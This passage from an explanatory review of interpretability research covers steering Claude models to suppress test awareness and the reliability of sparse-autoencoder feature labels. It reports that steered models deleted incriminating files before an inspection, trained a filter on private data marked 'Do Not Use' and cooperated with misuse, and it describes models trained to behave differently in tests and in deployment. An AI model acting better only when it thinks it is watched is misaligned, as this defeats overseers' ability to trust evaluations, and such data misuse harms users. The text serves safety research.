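| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
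| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, all 14 directions made the model mention tests much less often. For most of them, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%. The random features reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misaligned actions. With 100 prompts, 1% is a single response, so small differences between directions mean little.

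In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that had leaked a company's techniques to students and had a chance to delete the incriminating files before an inspection. Without steering, it refused. With the testing vs. conversation vector suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have made the model reason less well.

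Anthropic then tried the directions in 50 longer audits, in which a second model sets up a scenario and responds to Claude over several turns. It had to steer less strongly here because the model's output broke down more easily. Two directions, the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and the fictional vs. real contrast vector, increased several kinds of bad behaviour. With the SAE feature suppressed, the model trained a content filter on private user data marked "Do Not Use", while writing that this violated the policy.

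The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own. In the audits, it behaved no worse than the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested explains some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's better results.

The features were also weak predictors of what the model did without steering. Anthropic sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among those that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features that had risen during training distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. A feature can therefore have a clear effect when researchers change it strongly, yet explain little of the variation in the model's ordinary behaviour.

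### Did simple steering beat complex methods?

In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) presented the Sonnet 4.5 audit as a success for very simple methods. He said that subtracting "the difference in activations on a single pair of prompts" had worked, while ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models had been useless. The talk's published summary also describes simple steering as more effective than complex methods.

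The system card supports part of this. Vectors from single pairs of prompts worked and took almost no effort to make. But Nanda does not mention that ten of the 14 directions were SAE features, or that one of the two most effective directions in the audits was a feature. If "complex methods" includes SAEs, the audit doesn't show that they did worse. The audit also didn't test full reverse engineering, since Anthropic left tracing the model's internal mechanisms to future work.

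Nanda also says that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on misalignment because it realised when it was being tested. The research-sabotage results suggest that this claim is too strong, since suppressing awareness raised misaligned actions from zero to only a few percent, still far below Claude Sonnet 4's rate of over 40%. Some awareness may have survived the steering, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain if the model had no awareness of being tested.

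The audit doesn't support ranking features above contrast vectors either. The researchers chose steering strengths by hand, looking for visible effects without obvious breakdown, and the contrast vectors varied in length. They did not match features and contrast vectors on how much each reduced awareness or damaged the output. The comparison also did not include a prompt assuring the model that the scenario was real.

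### Tests on later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. According to Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, it again used SAE features and contrasting prompts, including prompts from his team's research. This time steering had less effect on behaviour. Anthropic reports that steering slightly increased misaligned actions in a blackmail scenario, where random features did not, and left them unchanged in two other scenarios. On tests of deception and sycophancy, some directions made Opus 4.5 behave worse and others better, and random vectors sometimes had effects of similar size.

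Hua suspects that training explains the difference. Anthropic had stopped training the model on scenarios resembling the honeypots, so Opus 4.5 may have relied less on recognising a test to remind it to behave well. His team had studied a cleaner case by training models to act one way in tests and another way in deployment. Steering made those models show their deployment behaviour during tests. Because the team had trained in both behaviours, it knew which one steering should bring out, which Anthropic could not know for Claude.

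The results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, are more favourable to dense vectors. Anthropic suppressed four directions related to awareness of tests, and only the "testing vs. conversation" direction had a substantial effect in its audits. Suppressing it made the model mention tests less and cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts. Suppressing the other directions or random controls had much less effect. On separate tests of blackmail, sabotage, deception and sycophancy, bad behaviour stayed near zero whichever direction Anthropic suppressed.

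In these experiments, steering had no significant effect on the accuracy of Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 on two sets of questions about practical laboratory biology. The researchers were testing whether the models were hiding knowledge, but the result also suggests that steering did not badly damage this ability. For Opus 4.6, they used a steering strength of 0.1 relative to the length of a typical activation, which they found was about the highest that kept broken or odd outputs negligible.

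A commenter on Hua's post pointed out that steering could make a model less willing to talk about a test without making it less aware of the test. Anthropic examined this in Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. In the blackmail scenario, suppressing "testing vs. conversation" almost eliminated spoken awareness and substantially reduced signs of unspoken awareness, but those signs remained fairly common.

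That makes the increase in misuse difficult to interpret. Opus 4.6 might be less safe in real use than in tests, or thinking about tests might be one of the ways it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of both possibilities and says it should not be hard to find out which is right.

The question is still open for newer models. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests and real use seem largely distinguishable in its internal representations. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

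### Which method needs the trait named first

Researchers have to think of a contrast before they can build a vector from it. "Testing" was an obvious choice once Sonnet 4.5 had started writing that it was in a test, and two short prompts were enough to build the vector. Heyman and Vandeputte also started from named traits when they built difference-of-means vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Researchers would not have thought of the toxic persona from a list of prompts about insecure code or car repairs.

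The SAE searches could start without naming such a trait, but they needed two versions of a model to compare and people to interpret the results. They also relied on some prior knowledge. Wang and colleagues selected the toxic persona feature by steering with candidate features and scoring the answers for misalignment, so they already had a test for the general behaviour. To see how much this mattered, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd, so a person reading the first 100 labels could have found them, but two of the ten finalists were not in the top 1,000. Wang and colleagues still did not know how to test which features cause misbehaviour without first knowing what misbehaviour to measure.

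At Anthropic, the contrast vectors helped researchers find features. Six features came from ad hoc searches rather than from comparing versions of the model. For example, the researchers looked for features active when the model mentioned a test, or for decoder directions similar to the contrast vectors. Only the four features that had risen during training are good examples of discovery by the SAE, and even there the model's remarks had already given the researchers a reason to look.

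Anthropic also found a way to make the change more visible without an SAE. It exaggerated the difference between the scores that Sonnet 4.5 and an older model gave to possible next tokens:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{new} + \alpha(\text{new} - \text{old}).$$

If a token scores 3 in the new model and 1 in the old one, setting $\alpha$ to 1 raises its score to 5. The amplified model mentioned tests more often, and often earlier in its answer. This method can reveal a change that nobody has named, but only if the change shows up in the text.

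A third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, suggests that Anthropic has continued to use the two kinds of direction for different jobs. *Section 4b* describes an automated system that monitored samples from the model's training using SAE features for deception, reward hacking and awareness of tests. According to another page, *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic used contrast vectors to suppress awareness of tests, which again made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

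## Whether a feature's label can be trusted

OpenAI's researchers found out what the toxic persona feature does by steering with it and scoring the answers. Someone who wants to clamp a feature called "deception" or "fairness" may know only its label. Labels are based on the texts that activate a feature, and the usual way of scoring a label only checks how well it predicts which other texts will activate the feature.

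### What a label's score measures

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version of this procedure. For each of 200 random features, a language model read up to 15 of the texts that activated the feature most strongly and wrote a short description of the feature. A second model read the description and 100 new texts, 50 of which activated the feature, and guessed which ones did. The score is the share of correct guesses, so a useless label gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

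The procedure involves no steering, so it tests the feature's encoder and not the decoder direction that clamping adds. A low score can mean either that the feature is hard to interpret or that the model described it badly. The research group EleutherAI raises this problem in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*.

### Whether SAEs with better labels steer better

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang and colleagues compared label scores with steering scores across 90 SAEs (five designs at six sparsity levels on each of three models). For each SAE, they scored the labels of 1,000 features, then steered with 100 of those features and graded the responses on AxBench's three criteria. They took the concept each response had to contain from the feature's label, so the steering score partly measures whether the label predicts the output.

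They measured agreement between the two scores with Kendall's $\tau$, which counts each pair of SAEs as +1 if the one with the better label score also steers better and −1 if it steers worse, then averages over all pairs. $\tau$ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Without ties, this means the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and the estimates for the two least sparse groups were slightly negative.

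Wang and colleagues then applied their confidence-based selection rule and reported that the correlation vanished. But this second figure, −0.069, compares label scores with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score after selection. Suppose the SAE with better labels improves from 0.20 to 0.40 and the other from 0.10 to 0.30. The first still steers better, but its gain is 100% and the second's is 200%, so this pair counts as −1. The result shows that label scores don't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but they may still predict which SAE steers better afterward.

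Both figures also compare averages over whole SAEs. The study didn't test whether, of two features in the same SAE, the one with the better label score is more likely to do what its label suggests, which an operator choosing between them needs to know.

### Good labels on random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE needs to learn meaningful directions to score well. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted kinds on the same data. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. The second let its decoder directions change during training but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or more. The third fixed its encoder directions at random values and learned the rest.

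The researchers compared label scores and three other measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs. Probing measures how well the single best feature detects a given concept, where guessing scores 0.5. In causal editing, they take an activation for "Paris", replace some of its feature activities with those for "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages success at making the intended change and success at leaving other facts alone.

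The table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The label score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a near-random decoder. With a random encoder, about 30% of the features still had label scores above 0.7.

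Two of the handicapped SAEs have an ordinary trained encoder. A feature in one of them can learn to activate on texts about lying even though its decoder direction is random or nearly random. The label "deception" would then accurately describe when the feature activates and would score highly, but clamping the feature would add a vector with little or no relation to deception.

Interpretable features are harder to explain when the encoder is random, because training didn't determine which texts activate them. One likely reason they occur is that a model gives similar texts similar activations, so the texts furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. The interpretable features from the handicapped SAEs included ones for future events and deadlines, measurements, and words expressing kindness.

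In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with random weights. In many settings, the label scores were close to those for trained models. Even a random network's activations contain information about the input words, so an SAE can find features for particular words without the model having learned any concept.

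### How much the random baselines show

In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues describe the baselines as matching trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single baseline achieved both scores. The SAE with a random decoder scored 0.69 for probing but only 0.554 for editing, while the one with a near-random decoder scored 0.73 for editing and 0.659 for probing. Across all models and layers tested, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two measures.

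The editing scores should also be compared with 0.5, because an edit that changed nothing would score 0 for the intended change and 1 for leaving other facts alone. The random decoder's 0.554 is therefore close to the score for doing nothing. At a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test can hardly separate good directions from bad ones in those cases.

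The near-random decoder is the strongest baseline for editing, but training can still change its directions considerably. A direction of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. A random starting point in 2,304 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given concept, so the trained direction could reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that concept, whereas two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these decoders have almost no chance of closely matching an arbitrary concept, but a partial match is still possible. However, when they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits the component at right angles to 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. Partial matches may therefore explain some of the result,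 but probably not all of it.

None of these tests steered with a single feature chosen by its label. The editing test used a learned selection of features and could swap many at once. The experiments show that a high label score isn't enough to validate a feature's direction. They leave open whether the directions in trained SAEs are better than random ones for steering, and Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that chosen features had larger effects than random ones.

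SAE researchers don't seem to have published a direct rebuttal. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites the baselines as complementary to its own audit of SAE benchmarks. Chanin found that label scores vary little between repeated scorings of the same SAE, but that they didn't reliably distinguish four variants of one SAE design. He couldn't check the scores against known features because his synthetic data contained no text to label.

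In an informal reply to the earlier work on random models, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results but thought the labelling procedure partly explained them, according to a commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*

Korznikov and colleagues have softened their conclusion. In the February 2026 abstract, they concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised paper, they present the findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

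### How many true features an SAE finds

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from features they chose. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four SAE designs with 3,200 features each and looked for the SAE direction most similar to each true direction.

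In the more realistic version, some true features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 43%. The February abstract reported only that SAEs recover 9%. In a version where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

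The test shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, but its percentages may not carry over to real models. Each artificial activation combines 20 features in 100 dimensions, whereas the SAEs in the table above use about 160 features in 2,304 dimensions, so true features interfere with each other much more in the artificial data. The artificial features occur independently, though, which should make them easier to separate than real ones.

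In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call most synthetic tests too small and unrealistic. Their benchmark has 16,384 features, many of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Chanin trained 35 smaller SAEs on it, and for nearly all of them, the average similarity between the SAE's directions and the true features matched to them was between 0.56 and 0.79. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on this benchmark, and TopK again recovered features best.

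If real SAEs also favour common features, deception would be harder to detect with them. Ordinary text contains far more commas and place names than attempts to deceive the reader, so an SAE is more likely to miss a deception feature or learn it poorly.

### Splitting, absorption and retraining

Even an accurate label can mislead about how much of a concept a feature covers. One reason is feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides a concept among several narrower features. Chanin gives the example of the letter L, which a dictionary might represent with one feature for the capital and another for the lower case. The "living room" feature that worked in English but not in French may be a similar case.

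A feature could likewise be labelled "fairness" even if it is active mainly on texts about hiring and all its strongest examples come from job advertisements. Clamping it to make loan decisions fairer may produce answers about recruitment, or no useful change, while other features that represent fairness in lending stay the same.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general feature stays inactive on some examples of its concept because a more specific feature activates in its place. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that training for sparsity encourages this when one concept is a special case of another.

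Suppose deception in general has the direction $(1, 0)$ and the details specific to financial fraud have the direction $(0, 1)$. A text about fraud then has the activation $(1, 1)$. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features to reconstruct this activation, each with an activity of 1, so its sparsity penalty is 2. The fraud feature can instead learn the direction $(1, 1)$ and reconstruct the activation by itself. Its activity is 1 and its direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to about 1.41. The deception feature can then learn the encoder direction $(1, -1)$, which makes it inactive on fraud but still active on other kinds of deception. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training pushes the SAE toward the second, which has the lower penalty.

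If an operator sets the deception feature to zero, nothing changes on texts about fraud, because the feature was already at zero there and the fraud feature still adds the general direction for deception. A conditional clamp that applies only when the deception feature is active will miss these texts too. The label score is unlikely to reveal the problem, because the test uses random texts as its inactive examples, and few of them will be about fraud.

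The features an SAE learns also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random numbers they started from. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Older designs that penalise total activity were more stable than TopK, even though TopK recovered the most features in the artificial test. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

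An operator who clamps a "deception" feature may be using a direction that another training run of the SAE would not have produced. This doesn't invalidate effects already measured with that feature on that model. But an operator who trains a new SAE would have to repeat the tests, because the new SAE may have no feature with that label, or may have one that steers differently.

### Labelling what a feature writes

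Some of these problems would be easier to spot if labels also covered the decoder. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a simple check that needs no text, the dot product of a feature's encoder and decoder directions:

$$a_i = w_i \cdot d_i.$$

If an activation is exactly $\alpha d_i$, an encoder without an offset gives the feature an activity of $\alpha(w_i \cdot d_i)$, and the decoder recovers the original only when $a_i = w_i \cdot d_i = 1$. A value near zero suggests that what the feature detects has little to do with what it adds. Across features, $a_i$ correlates only weakly with label scores (0.32), so each explains about 10% of the variation in the other. The deception feature in the fraud example would pass this test, since $(1, -1) \cdot (1, 0) = 1$.

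Liu and colleagues go further with DAFI, an AI agent that writes separate descriptions of the texts that activate a feature and the tokens that change when someone intervenes on it. A third score rates how well DAFI explains the relation between the two. In more than 92% of the cases they compared, this score matched human ratings on whether an explanation was acceptable. With a label like this, users would have known that the month feature promotes years. It would help less with a behaviour such as bias, which may not show up in the next few tokens.

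### What a vector's name and a prompt tell the operator

No experiment seems to have tested how well people can predict the effects of steering from a feature's label, compared with a dense vector's examples or a prompt. AxBench comes closest, because it gave all three methods the same concept names and checked whether the concept appeared in the output. SAE features scored lowest of the three, but the scores also include fluency and instruction following, so a low score doesn't always mean the feature's label was wrong.

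A dense vector's maker chooses its name, and calculating the vector doesn't test whether that name is accurate. In DeepMind's early data, only the harmless requests included questions. A difference-of-means vector built from that data would have been named "harmful intent", but it would also have pointed from questions towards instructions. Wang and colleagues give this mixing of meanings as a reason to use SAEs, although they didn't test dense vectors.

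The operator can at least read the examples used to make a dense vector, and averaging the same activations always gives the same vector. The examples show what their maker meant to vary, but the operator has to read carefully to notice what else varied with it. Reading them won't reveal most side effects, such as the ones Ong and colleagues measured.

A prompt is the easiest of the three to read, and it can include conditions that a label can't, such as "avoid stereotypes, but answer factual questions about group differences". But a reader can't tell from its wording how it changes the model's activations, and sometimes can't predict the output either, as Anthropic found with its prompts about abortion.
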